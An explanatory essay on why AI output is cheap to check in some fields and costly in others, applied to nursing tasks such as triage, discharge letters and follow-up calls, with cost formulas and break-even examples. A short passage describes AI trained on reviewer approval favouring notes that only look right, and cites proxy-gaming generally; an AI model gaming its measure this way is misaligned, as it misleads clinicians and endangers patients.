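# Why AI work is cheap to check in some fields and costly in others, and what this means for automating nursing and clinical tasks

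## The argument that AI can take over only what people can cheaply check

According to one argument about artificial intelligence (AI) and jobs, AI can take over a task only if people can check its results quickly and cheaply. AI researchers used the idea in 2025 to explain why AI systems improve faster at programming and mathematics than at most other work. Economists have since used it to consider which work an organisation can safely hand over to AI. The argument is harder to apply to nursing and medicine, because many clinical tasks end in a judgement about a person rather than a document.

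Solving a sudoku may take half an hour, but anyone can confirm the solution in a minute by looking for a repeated digit in the rows, columns and boxes. If an AI system reads a patient's electronic record overnight and reports that the patient is stable, reading the report takes a second, but confirming it takes a trip to the bedside, a fresh set of vital signs, a look at the patient's skin and a question or two. Some of the information needed to confirm it was never in the record. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at Berkeley, mentions how patients walk and how they answer questions. The same article describes how a hospital AI system flagged an elderly woman for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and the charge nurse told Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, to start intravenous fluids. Hart examined her and saw a dialysis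 catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and the fluid could have ended up in her lungs. He refused, and a doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

An *output* is anything the AI produces, such as a draft message, a note, an alert, a phone call or a treatment decision. *Verification*, or checking, means finding out whether a particular output is correct and safe to act on. The *verification cost* is the time, skill, delay and equipment needed to check one output to a stated standard. The standard matters a good deal because a glance at a monitor and a full examination can both check whether a patient is "stable", but the examination takes more time and skill. *Substitution* means replacing hours of human work with AI, rather than helping the same people do the work. For example, AI that speeds up charting helps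 nurses if they spend the saved time with patients, but it substitutes for nursing hours if the ward then rosters one nurse fewer.

With those terms the argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems make mistakes, and a wrong output often looks just like a right one.
2. Acting on a wrong output does harm, so someone must check each output before anyone acts on it.
3. Checking has a cost, which differs greatly from task to task.
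4. Where the check costs as much as doing the task by hand, handing the task to AI saves no work.
5. Therefore AI can take over only those tasks whose outputs people can check for less than the work itself costs.

Premises 1 and 3 are hard to dispute. Premise 2 is weaker than it looks, because a hospital might test a system on thousands of cases and then let it act unchecked. Premise 4 also doesn't fully support the conclusion. Even if AI saves no hours of work, a hospital could have other reasons to use it, such as having nobody available at three in the morning.

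### The training version and the deployment version

People who make this argument often conflate a claim about what AI can learn to do well with a claim about what an organisation can rely on once the AI has learned it.

The training version starts from reinforcement learning, a method in which a model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule rewards the good ones, and the training process adjusts the model to produce more like them. No scoring rule, no training of this kind. In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turned this into a "verifier's law": the easier it is to check the solutions to a problem, the easier it is, in proportion, to train AI on that problem, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He broke verifiability down into five conditions:

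1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: a check takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem from better to worse.

The sudoku meets at least the first four criteria, while the claim "the patient is stable" does poorly on most of them. Two experienced nurses may disagree about it, the check takes minutes, a nurse can visit only one bed at a time, and a normal blood pressure at noon is only weak evidence of the patient's condition that evening. Wei also pointed out that for some tasks, checking an answer takes longer than proposing one. Anyone can invent a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it benefits a general population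 would take years.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reached much the same conclusion in *Verifiability* (November 2025) by comparing AI with earlier computing. He argued that in the 1980s the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a job was whether someone could specify the work as a fixed procedure, as with bookkeeping. For AI, he thinks the best predictor is whether a system can practise the work, which requires a setting where it can start again, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each.

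Neither of them wrote that AI will solve only what is easy to verify, and this doesn't follow from "AI will solve everything that is easy to verify". Karpathy allowed that AI could also become skilled at unverifiable tasks, though it would have to do so through imitation, or through generalisation with "fingers crossed". The training version of the argument therefore supports a forecast about how quickly AI will take over different tasks, but not a limit on which tasks it can take over.

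Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, tried to measure something close to the training version of this argument across the US economy. They had language models rate 17,951 task descriptions from O\*NET, a database of American occupations. Tasks that need a body scored zero, and these made up 43.9% of the tasks with valid scores. The models rated the rest from 1 to 10 on eight properties, including how the result can be verified, how easily software can simulate the setting and how soon feedback arrives. Verification averaged 5.2, lower than every other property except the variety of cases, at 4.4. Hospitalists, the doctors who care for patients on hospital wards, rank high on an older index of exposure to language models and low on this one. Air traffic controllers and power plant operators show the reverse pattern, since their instruments give immediate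 feedback.

This gives the argument only limited support. The scores are language models' estimates of what AI could learn, and Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink warn that exposure is likely to differ from actual automation. Verification also counts for only an eighth of each score. Hospitalists rank low largely because their physical tasks score zero, so their rank may reflect the need for physical work more than any difficulty in checking.

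*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies the argument to deployment. It holds that an organisation can safely automate a task if and only if the AI does the work for less than a person's wage and verifying the result costs less than the organisation is willing to spend on verification. In the paper's model, verification costs more when errors take longer to appear and less when the checker is more experienced. People don't need to understand how the AI reached its answer if they can establish that the answer is right. *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray's account of this research for MIT's business school, describes early uses of AI that fit this pattern. They clustered in summarising text, generating images and writing code, where people can check the result quickly.

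The two versions lead to different conclusions when the *ground truth*, the fact that settles whether an output was right, is available during training but not at the time of use. Wei gives the example of a competition mathematics problem, which is trivial to mark with the answer key in hand. Old patient records work like an answer key. Suppose a hospital trains a model on a million closed cases, each with a record of what later happened to the patient, and the model becomes better than any nurse at predicting who will deteriorate. When a nurse uses the model on a current patient, the outcome hasn't happened yet, so it is as hard as before to tell whether that particular prediction is wrong.

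Some work is hard to score automatically but quick for a person to check. There is no automatic score for whether a discharge letter will make sense to a frightened 80-year-old, so it is difficult to train a model to write one by trial and reward. A model that learned by imitation may still write a good letter, and a nurse who knows the patient can judge it in a couple of minutes.

The effort needed to check a task can also change over time. Wei observed that work done in advance, such as writing test cases for a program, makes every later check easier. In *Agentic Verification*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) described AI agents doing this for themselves. He wrote that knowing whether code is correct has become the bottleneck in programming, but that programmers can now ask an agent to write the tests that once made good code expensive. A task that is too hard to check this year may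 therefore become easy enough later. It is less clear whether this will happen in bedside care, since no one can write a test suite for a patient.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Both versions rest on the intuition that checking an answer is generally easier than coming up with one. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth disputed this in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He traced the intuition to a famous question in computer science, whether P equals NP. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are hard to solve. But that belief concerns only problems already selected for being easy to check. For problems outside the class, checking can be harder than generating. For example, it is trivial to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method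 can decide whether any given program will stop. Scientific American's *Why is Turing's halting problem unsolvable?* explains Alan Turing's 1936 proof of this.

Commenters mostly discussed whether this matters for delegating work. One argued from everyday experience that reviewing a paper is easier than writing it, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. A person who delegates work can also send it back. A buyer who can't tell whether a program will stop can ask for a clearer one. This is a good answer for documents, since a nurse can reject a confusing note. But clinicians need to know quickly whether a patient is bleeding internally, even when the evidence is unclear.

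A defender of the post replied that checking becomes hard when there is an adversary, even an implicit one, because the checker has to be ready for every possible input while the adversary needs only one that gets through. The defender argued that reviewing papers seems easy because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if a missed error carried a death sentence. The other side answered that hardly anyone would dare to write a paper on those terms either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching problems. The two sides disagree about how reliable checking must be. A meaningful chance of catching problems may be enough for a billing query, but it is a poor standard for a drug dose.

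The adversary is partly relevant to nursing, even though hospital software is not normally designed to deceive anyone. Catalini and colleagues describe how an AI system that optimises a measurable stand-in for quality can satisfy the measure without achieving what it was intended to promote. If training rewards notes that reviewers approve of, it will to some extent favour notes that only look right, and reviewers are least able to catch the errors in those.

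Another exchange in the comments is more relevant to clinical work. It is very hard to tell whether a piece of software has a security hole, but fairly easy to confirm a correct claim that a particular hole exists, so AI could point out problems for people to confirm. A sceptic replied that confirming problems one at a time never shows that none remain. One look is enough to confirm that a patient has a dialysis catheter, but confirming that a patient is stable means ruling out a whole range of possible problems.

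Formal work in computer science gives some support to the more optimistic side. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, gives a precise sense in which finding true statements about a program is harder than checking statements that somebody has already supplied. This doesn't contradict Wentworth, because the checker in his example receives only a program, with no reason to believe that it stops. One commenter objected that the checker could ask for a proof along with the program and send back any program whose proof is too hard to follow. Similarly, a clinical note is far easier to check if it links each statement to a line in the record.

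Wentworth returned to the subject in June 2024 in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a post about his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. He wrote that most of the goods in his house are probably bad in ways he hasn't noticed and would have paid to avoid, and that manufacturers have little reason to fix faults buyers don't see. In his view, people's own competence limits what they can delegate. One commenter replied that anyone who tries hard enough can find faults in anything, and that a buyer with limited time needs only to end up better off. Another said that people who produce something themselves can stay within what they understand, whereas checking exposes them to whatever someone else came up with. This seems to apply to nursing notes, since a colleague checking an AI's note on a shift has to reconstruct what the nurse who worked it already knows.

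Wentworth is right that there is no general rule that checking is cheap. This doesn't defeat the argument about jobs, because premise 3 is only that the cost of checking varies. But without a general rule, someone has to estimate that cost for each task, against a stated standard.

### Cannot, should not, will not

"AI can take over only what people can check" can mean at least three things. It may mean that AI *cannot* do work that people cannot check, or that handing over such work would save no labour. It may mean that organisations *should not* hand it over, because errors would go undetected. Or it may be a prediction that organisations *will not* hand it over.

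Catalini and colleagues defend the warning but reject the prediction. Their two conditions define what an organisation can automate safely, but they add that failing the verification condition "does not necessarily stop the deployment of the remainder". A firm can rationally deploy unverified AI because it keeps the savings while other people bear part of the harm. They expect more checking in healthcare than in most industries, because liability and regulation there make failure expensive. Even so, their forecast contradicts the "only" in the popular argument, because AI may well take over work that is too expensive for anyone to check, and that work would go unchecked.

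Individual workers face a similar temptation, as Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show with a mathematical model. A worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI and check the result, or delegate it and not check. In their illustrative numbers the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure; the employer gains 14 or loses 12, and also bears 0.3 of the worker's effort. Take a worker who is no good at spotting AI errors, so that checking is wasted effort, and for whom doing the task by hand costs 3 units:

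| | Value to the worker | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 3 = 1.5 | 0.75 × 14 − 0.25 × 12 − 0.3 × 3 = 6.6 |
| Delegated, unchecked | 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1 | 0.65 × 14 − 0.35 × 12 = 4.9 |

In the model, the worker delegates and the employer is worse off, even though nobody is lazy or fooled by the machine. Huang and colleagues also find that a small difference in skill at catching errors can separate a worker who checks from one who doesn't. The numbers are invented, and the utility function leaves out a nurse's professional and moral reasons to check. Still, the model shows that when checking takes a lot of effort, workers may check less instead of using AI less.

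The strict claim that AI cannot take over work that is hard to check would be false if AI reached expert level at tasks that nobody knows how to score automatically. A lasting gap between AI's progress on those tasks and on tasks that can be scored automatically would support the weaker claim that AI takes over hard-to-check work more slowly. Job figures test these claims only roughly. *AI came for work that is easy to grade* (Neely, 2026) cites a study that found freelance posts for writing and coding fell 21% relative to posts for manual skills in the eight months after ChatGPT's launch. But manual work also requires physical action, which could explain the difference, and good writing is not especially easy to grade.

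Testing the claim about saving work requires timing tasks. If using AI and adequately checking its output takes as long as the old way, the claim holds for that task. It fails if total staff hours fall with no rise in errors, either because the check turned out to be quick or because the system was reliable enough not to need one.

The claim that AI should not take over work people can't cheaply check should be judged by harm to patients. If patients fared at least as well under an unchecked system as under ordinary care, that would be strong evidence against a blanket rule. Errors that a review would have caught are evidence for keeping the review.

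The "will not" reading is the easiest to refute, because it fails if organisations hand AI work they can't cheaply check. Hospitals turning down capable systems because they couldn't afford the reviewers would support it. Hart's case is evidence against it, because the charge nurse ordered fluids based on the alert before Hart had examined the patient. But that is a single incident, as recalled by the nurse involved, and the hospital declined to discuss it. A pilot project in Utah is harder to dismiss. Scientific American reports that a chatbot there renews prescriptions, even though physician associations object to removing human oversight.

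## What makes a piece of clinical work cheap or costly to check

Six questions about a task give a better estimate of the effort needed to check its output than the output's length does. A nurse can compare a two-page letter with the chart at a desk, but has to walk to the bedside to check the single word "stable".

### Is there an agreed right answer?

If a child weighs 12 kg and the doctor has ordered 15 mg of paracetamol per kilogram, the dose is 180 mg. If two nurses get different figures, at least one of them has made a mistake, and they can quickly find out who. Some much harder problems have answers that are just as easy to check. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but confirming a proposed pair takes a split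 second.

Nobody can settle in that way whether the part of a program that people see is good. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) compares a database to a car's engine and the visible part of a program to the seat, where correctness depends on guidelines, demand and taste.

Emergency triage falls somewhere in between. On the Emergency Severity Index, a nurse gives each arriving patient a level from 1, the most urgent, to 5. *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool* (Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues, 2015) could measure the accuracy of Swiss nurses because it used 30 written teaching cases, which have a correct level. Real patients have no correct level set in advance, so for *Triage accuracy and causes of mistriage* (Moon, Shim and colleagues, 2019), three experts had to decide the "true" level of 1,267 patients afterwards,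 on a similar Korean scale.

Nurses and doctors mostly agree about triage, but not always. *Accuracy of the Emergency Department Triage System using the Emergency Severity Index* reports a weighted kappa of 0.701 between them at one hospital, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, reviewed 5.3 million adult visits to 21 US emergency departments. They estimated that staff had assigned the wrong level to about a third of the patients and had identified only 66% of the critically ill. So if AI software puts a patient at level 3 and a nurse would have chosen 2, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong.

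### Is the evidence in the output, in the record, or only in the patient?

Sometimes a checker needs only the output. Cook gives the example of a differential equation. A student who doubts a solution can put it into the equation and see whether it works, without knowing how anyone found it. Other checks require more than the output. Someone checking a quotation in an essay has to look it up in the book, and someone checking that a roof doesn't leak has to inspect the roof, preferably when it's raining.

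Clinical outputs also differ in how much work they take to check. A dose calculation can show the patient's weight and the order next to the result, but checking a discharge letter means opening the record it summarises. For many other outputs, even the record isn't enough. Jenny Alderden, a nursing professor who develops algorithms to predict pressure injuries (bedsores), gives an example in Boise State's podcast *A.I. in Healthcare*. A patient falls at home and lies on the floor for some time before anyone comes. This is very hard on the skin, but the electronic record often doesn't mention it, so the algorithm predicts a low risk. The nurse has talked to the family and knows the risk is higher.

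A second person who checked that score against the record would probably approve it, because they would be missing the same information. Alderden points out that hospitals keep electronic records mostly for billing. Recorded numbers may also be wrong, for example because the blood pressure machine needs recalibrating.

### How long until the truth shows?

*Feedback delay* is the time between producing an output and finding out whether it was correct. Catalini and colleagues contrast a compiler error, which appears in milliseconds, with a venture capital investment, which may take years to succeed or fail. On a ward, a blood test can check an AI's estimate of a patient's potassium level the same day. If the AI predicts that the patient will develop a pressure injury, it takes days to find out whether the prediction was correct, but the nurse has to decide tonight whether to order a special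 mattress. The checker therefore has to judge the prediction by what is visible now, such as the state of the skin and whether the patient can turn over unaided.

Good care also makes it harder to tell whether a prediction was right. Suppose the software predicts a pressure injury, the nurses turn the patient every two hours, and the skin stays intact. The prediction may have been wrong, or the turning may have worked. Waiting longer won't show which, so the hospital would have to compare many patients to learn whether the predictions are any good.

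### How skilled must the checker be?

Anyone who can multiply can check a paracetamol dose, but judging whether a dark patch on a heel is a bruise or the start of a deep pressure injury takes someone with experience assessing them. That person costs more per hour and may not be on duty at night.

Sometimes nobody available has the skill to check the work. Jason Blomquist, another nursing professor on the Boise State podcast, gave a dataset to GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, and asked it for a plan of analysis. He adjusted the plan and the model ran it, but he didn't know enough statistics to tell whether it had done so properly. He asked colleagues with more expertise, including Alderden, and they couldn't verify it either. The output was fluent and detailed, which made it seem good to people who had no way to confirm that it was. This is only one analysis, and it involved research rather than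 a patient.

### Can the checker see what is missing?

A doctor who compares every sentence of a discharge letter with the chart can catch false statements, but won't notice from this check that the letter leaves out a biopsy whose result hasn't come back yet. To find the omission, the doctor would have to start from the chart and decide what belongs in the letter, which is a good part of the work of writing it.

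Cook describes a similar difficulty in mathematics, where showing that a problem has no solution is usually harder than showing that it has one. For some problems, a "certificate of infeasibility" proves that no solution exists. The nearest thing in a hospital is a form with required headings. If the form says "Results pending: none", a reader can look that up and find that it is false, whereas it is easy to miss that a note never mentions pending results. The form helps only with omissions that its designers foresaw.

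### What does a missed error cost, and can anyone undo it?

Some errors are easier to reverse than others. A programmer can restore the previous version of a faulty web page, but someone who sends money to the wrong account may never get it back. In a clinic, a second message may be enough to correct an unclear sentence sent to a patient, while ten times the intended dose of morphine can stop a patient's breathing. An antidote helps only if someone notices the overdose in time, so whether an error is reversible depends partly on how soon people find it.

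The harm an error could cause affects how thorough a check should be, not how long any particular check takes. For a low-risk drug, a glance at the calculation may be enough, but for morphine a hospital may want a second nurse to work out the dose without seeing the first answer. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but the morphine check takes several times as much work.

### Why code and proofs are cheap to check

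Code with tests is easy to check by the standard of most of these questions. Programmers write down the result they expect, and a computer compares it with the actual result, usually quickly. Running the tests takes little skill, and a failure before release harms nobody. Tests are weaker at catching omissions, because they cover only the inputs they try.

In *formal verification*, people state precisely what a program must do, then prove mathematically that it does. As *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* explains, a passing proof holds for every possible input, and a successful proof of the opposite gives a concrete case where the code fails. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses for language models because the checker will reject any nonsense the model invents and make it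 try again.

Two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem show how differently work can be checked. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify by hand. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its model Claude wrote a computer-checked proof in 11 days. That proof is 13 million lines long, too long for anyone to read carefully, but nobody has to because a computer checks it.

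Until recently, formal verification was itself far too expensive for most software, because writing the proofs took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) shows how far preparation can lower that cost. Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, began with "fuzz tests" that already existed for 123 open-source software libraries. A fuzz test feeds a program large numbers of odd inputs and watches for a crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the steps:

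1. Anthropic turned the expected outcome of each test into a precise statement about the compiled program, namely that it exits normally on any input under 64 MB.
2. Claude wrote a proof of that statement.
3. The core of a proof checker called Rocq checked the proof against the statement.

The work took a few weeks, but much of what made it possible already existed, including the fuzz tests and the proof checker. With those in place, checking another proof takes computer time and very little human attention.

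However, the proofs rule out only crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (conditions the programmers wrote into the code) at 239 entry points. A program that turned 180 mg into 1,800 mg and then exited normally could still pass. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such errors, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. They rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The proofs also assume a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of the processor and the Linux operating system, so they hold on a real machine only as far as it behaves like the model.

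People therefore still have to check what the proof is about. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that proved security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. Its AI agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine model that the user has to trust. Having one line to trust for every 250 lines of proof greatly reduces what people have to check, but a mistake in the trusted lines could undermine all the rest. Keles wants people to name the properties that have been proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

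A ward could define "stable" as a heart rate between 50 and 100, a systolic blood pressure above 100 and an oxygen saturation above 94%. Software could then check in a second whether a patient meets that definition. But the check would be quick because the claim had become narrower, and a patient who is bleeding slowly into the abdomen can meet all three conditions for hours.

### A formula for the cost of checking

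Catalini and colleagues reduce the cost of checking to a formula: the expert's wage, times the feedback delay, divided by experience. In slightly simplified notation:

*c*(*i*) = *w*(*S*) × *t*(*i*) ÷ *S*

- *i* is the task.
- *c* is what it costs a person to verify the output.
- *t* is the feedback delay, the time until the truth about the output comes out.
- *S* is the checker's stock of experience. An experienced person can often foresee a slow outcome without waiting for it.
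- *w* is the checker's wage, or more exactly the value of whatever else the expert could be doing. It depends on *S* because experienced people earn more.

If a task's outcome takes four hours to appear, checking it costs 40 × 4 ÷ 1 = $160 for a new nurse with an experience level (*S*) of 1 and a wage of $40 an hour. For an expert with an *S* of 2 and a wage of $60, it costs 60 × 4 ÷ 2 = $120, but at a wage of $100 it costs $200. Experience lowers the cost only if it grows faster than the wage, and Catalini and colleagues suspect that the wage often grows faster for scarce experts. They also expect *S* to fall, because people gain experience by doing the routine work that AI is taking over. Alderden has a related worry about nursing students, who she thinks must learn to make decisions without software, since it may be wrong or the whole system may go down.

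The paper's two conditions for safe automation, cheap AI and affordable checking, divide work into four zones. Checking is affordable if its cost, *c*, is below the organisation's budget for it, *B*. The clinical examples in the table are illustrations and don't come from the paper.

| | Checking is affordable | Checking is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is cheaper than a person** | Safe Industrial Zone: calculating a dose | Runaway Risk Zone: predicting which patients will deteriorate |
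| **AI is not cheaper** | Human Artisan Zone: putting a drip into a vein | Pure Tacit Zone: comforting a dying patient's family |

The Runaway Risk Zone holds the work that firms may hand over unchecked.

The zones are useful, but the formula behind them treats delay as labour. Suppose a prediction about a pressure injury takes five days, or 120 hours, to confirm or refute. For the new nurse in the example, the formula gives a cost of $4,800. But nurses might look at the skin for three minutes on each of ten shifts, which is half an hour of work and costs $20. The formula can also underestimate the cost. When an AI system summarises a 400-page chart, the facts needed to check the summary are already in the chart, so the feedback delay and the calculated cost are both close to zero. Yet a careful check could take a doctor all morning.

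Catalini and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. Their measure of verification includes both the time spent checking and "the duration of liability", the period in which the checker is answerable for an undiscovered error. This suits an investor who is responsible for a fund for ten years better than a nurse who hands the patient over at the end of the shift, although the hospital remains liable. If the cost comes from liability, it should also depend on how much harm the error can do. The formula has no term for harm, so it assigns the same cost to a misspelt name and a tenfold overdose if both are discovered after an hour.

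In the paper, harm instead affects the budget *B*, which rises with the organisation's liability. This is reasonable, but it has the odd consequence that higher stakes can move a task from the Runaway Risk Zone into the Safe Industrial Zone, because *B* rises while *c* stays the same. In practice, higher stakes also call for a more thorough check, which would raise *c*.

The formula rightly accounts for delay. One of the paper's examples is thalidomide, which chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term side effects. A quick inspection of the drug would have revealed nothing about them. But a hospital can estimate the minutes of work, the wait and the possible harm more easily if it treats them as separate quantities.

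### Eight clinical tasks

The scores in this table are the author's judgement, not measurements. A score of 1 means the answer to the question makes checking easy, and 3 means it makes checking hard. For evidence, 1 means it is in the output, 2 in the record and 3 only with the patient or other people. For delay, 1 means minutes, 2 means hours or about a day, and 3 means longer. The total leaves out harm, which has its own column because it determines how thorough the check should be.

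| Task | Agreed answer | Evidence | Delay | Skill | Omissions | Total (5–15) | Harm of a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose calculation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Pain assessment, patient able to talk | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Discharge letter | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Reply to a patient's online message | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Medication list on admission | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 3 |
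| Wound assessment | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| Emergency triage | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Watching for deterioration | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 13 | 3 |

The totals give only a rough ranking. Adding the scores treats every question as equally important, but sometimes one answer matters more than all the others. A 3 for evidence means that someone has to see the patient or make a phone call, however low the other scores are. The scores also depend on how the output is defined. The dose calculation's 5 covers only the arithmetic. If the child's weight in the record is a year old, the dose can be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct.

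The medication list is slow to check, even though it has a right answer and most of it is already in a computer, because the record mainly shows what doctors have prescribed, not what the patient takes. She may have stopped her blood pressure tablets because they made her dizzy, and may be taking ibuprofen from the supermarket and her husband's sleeping pills. To find out, somebody has to ask her, call the pharmacy or look in her bag. Even if every drug on the list is correct, a blood thinner from another clinic may be missing. Comparing the list with the record is much quicker, but it only shows whether the AI copied the record accurately.

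Pain ratings are also surprisingly easy to check, given how subjective pain seems. If an AI-written note gives a patient's pain as 3 out of 10, a colleague can ask the patient, whose answer settles the question. Asking takes no specialist training. The task scores 8 only when the patient can answer. If the patient is sedated or has advanced dementia, the nurse has to judge from grimaces, restlessness and whether the patient flinches when moved. Two experienced nurses may then disagree, with nobody to settle it, and the task would score about 14.

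## Calculating whether AI plus a human check saves time

A ten-minute check can save time on a task that would take a person an hour, but not on one that would take five minutes, so a hospital can't decide whether to hand a task to AI just from how easy the work is to check. It has to compare the minutes staff would spend doing the task with the minutes they would spend checking and repairing the AI's work, and then allow for the errors they miss.

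### The break-even rule

Suppose a nurse phones patients the day after they go home and asks about pain, fever and medicines. If an AI system makes the calls instead, the nurse no longer spends that time on the phone, but has to read every transcript and repeat the call whenever the transcript turns out to be wrong. On average:

Time saved per task = time by hand − checking time − (AI error rate × detection rate × time to redo)

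The *detection rate* is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer catches. It is in the brackets because the nurse redoes a call only if the AI got it wrong and the nurse noticed. AI plus a check breaks even when checking and redoing together take as long as doing the work without AI.

Here is an example with invented figures. A call takes the nurse 12 minutes and reading the transcript takes 4. The AI errs in 8% of calls, the nurse catches 70% of the errors, and redoing a call takes another 12 minutes.

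12 − 4 − (0.08 × 0.70 × 12) = 7.3 minutes, or 61% of the time by hand

Over 100 calls, the nurse would spend 400 minutes reading transcripts and only 67 minutes redoing calls, so a more accurate AI would save little extra time. Cutting its error rate from 8% to 1% would raise the saving only to 7.9 minutes per call, or 66%. Even a perfect AI could save no more than 67% if the nurse still read every transcript.

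A slower check makes much more difference to the saving. A transcript won't show that the patient misheard a question, or said she was fine because she wanted to end the call. If the nurse has to spend 10 minutes on the phone confirming the patient's answers, instead of 4 minutes reading the transcript, the saving falls to 1.3 minutes, or 11%.

The rule also leaves out false alarms. If the nurse wrongly rejected 5% of the correct transcripts, redoing them unnecessarily would take an average of 0.55 minutes per call, not much less than the 0.67 minutes for the necessary redos.

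*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test of AI models on work from 44 occupations, provides some real figures for the same calculation. Experts estimated that a task took them 404 minutes on average, while reviewing an AI's version took 109 minutes. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, produced its version about 90 times faster than an expert, but graders preferred its work to the expert's only 39% of the time. If an expert reviews every version and redoes the rejected ones from scratch, the work goes only 1.12 times faster than without AI. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, the work would have gone slower than without AI.

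Models have improved a great deal since then, which raises the share of work that passes but doesn't shorten the review. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, the independent researcher Solomon Lijo calculates that review time alone would have limited GPT-5 to a speed-up of 3.6 times, even if the experts had accepted everything it wrote. The 109 minutes are the time graders took to compare versions, and a careful check at work may take more or less time.

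### Counting the errors that get through

In the phone example, the nurse misses 30% of the AI's errors, so 2.4% of all calls go into the record with a mistake. Some of those mistakes will cost somebody time later, or hurt a patient. But nurses make mistakes too, and nobody was checking the nurse's calls before. The fair charge against the AI is therefore for the errors beyond those that people make when working alone:

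Net saving = time saved − harm per missed error × (share of AI errors missed − share of errors people make alone)

Both shares are out of all calls. Suppose a nurse working unchecked gets 2% of calls wrong and each missed error does 300 minutes' worth of harm. The extra harm is 300 × (0.024 − 0.020) = 1.2 minutes per call, and the saving falls from 7.3 minutes to 6.1.

A manager who forgot that the nurse also makes mistakes would count the full 2.4% against the AI. That comes to 7.2 minutes per call and reduces the saving to about 0.1 minutes, so the AI would wrongly look worthless.

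The time saved depends heavily on how often a nurse working alone makes errors, which hospitals may not know. If the nurse errs in 1% of calls, the saving drops to 3.1 minutes; at 3%, it rises to 9.1 minutes, because the AI and the nurse together then make fewer errors than the nurse alone. Lijo recommends that auditors review finished work from nurses working alone and from nurses working with AI, without knowing which is which. He also recommends timing both, since software developers in one study misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

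The 300 minutes are harder to defend. They might represent the staff time it takes to sort out a wrong entry, but a death can't fairly be converted into minutes. Lijo avoids choosing a figure by calculating how much harm per error would cancel the saving. For the phone calls this is 7.3 ÷ 0.004, or about 30 hours. He does the same for an experiment that gave management consultants a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and some training in using it finished in 26.2 minutes instead of 37.7, but only 60% got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those without GPT-4. The AI was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to put right.

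The trade can also go the other way. In a trial that Lijo cites, physicians with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case and reasoned better. In the phone example, ringing the patient looks like a poor check because it saves so little time, but it would probably catch more errors than reading does. Suppose it catches 95%:

| Check (invented figures) | Staff time saved | Calls with a missed error | Net saving at 300 minutes of harm |
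|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the transcript | 7.3 minutes | 2.4% | 6.1 minutes |
| Ringing the patient | 1.1 minutes | 0.4% | 5.9 minutes |

The two checks are almost equal, and ringing the patient is better if a missed error does more than 312 minutes of harm. However, most of the benefit of ringing is avoided harm, which doesn't free any staff time.

### How long should a check take?

The example so far assumes four minutes of reading. Lijo models checking as a search in which each further minute catches a smaller share of the errors. If four minutes catch 70%, eight catch 91%. With 300 minutes of harm per error, the best reading time under his formula is about 6.4 minutes, which catches 86%. The longer check frees less staff time but raises the net saving from 6.1 minutes to 7.3.

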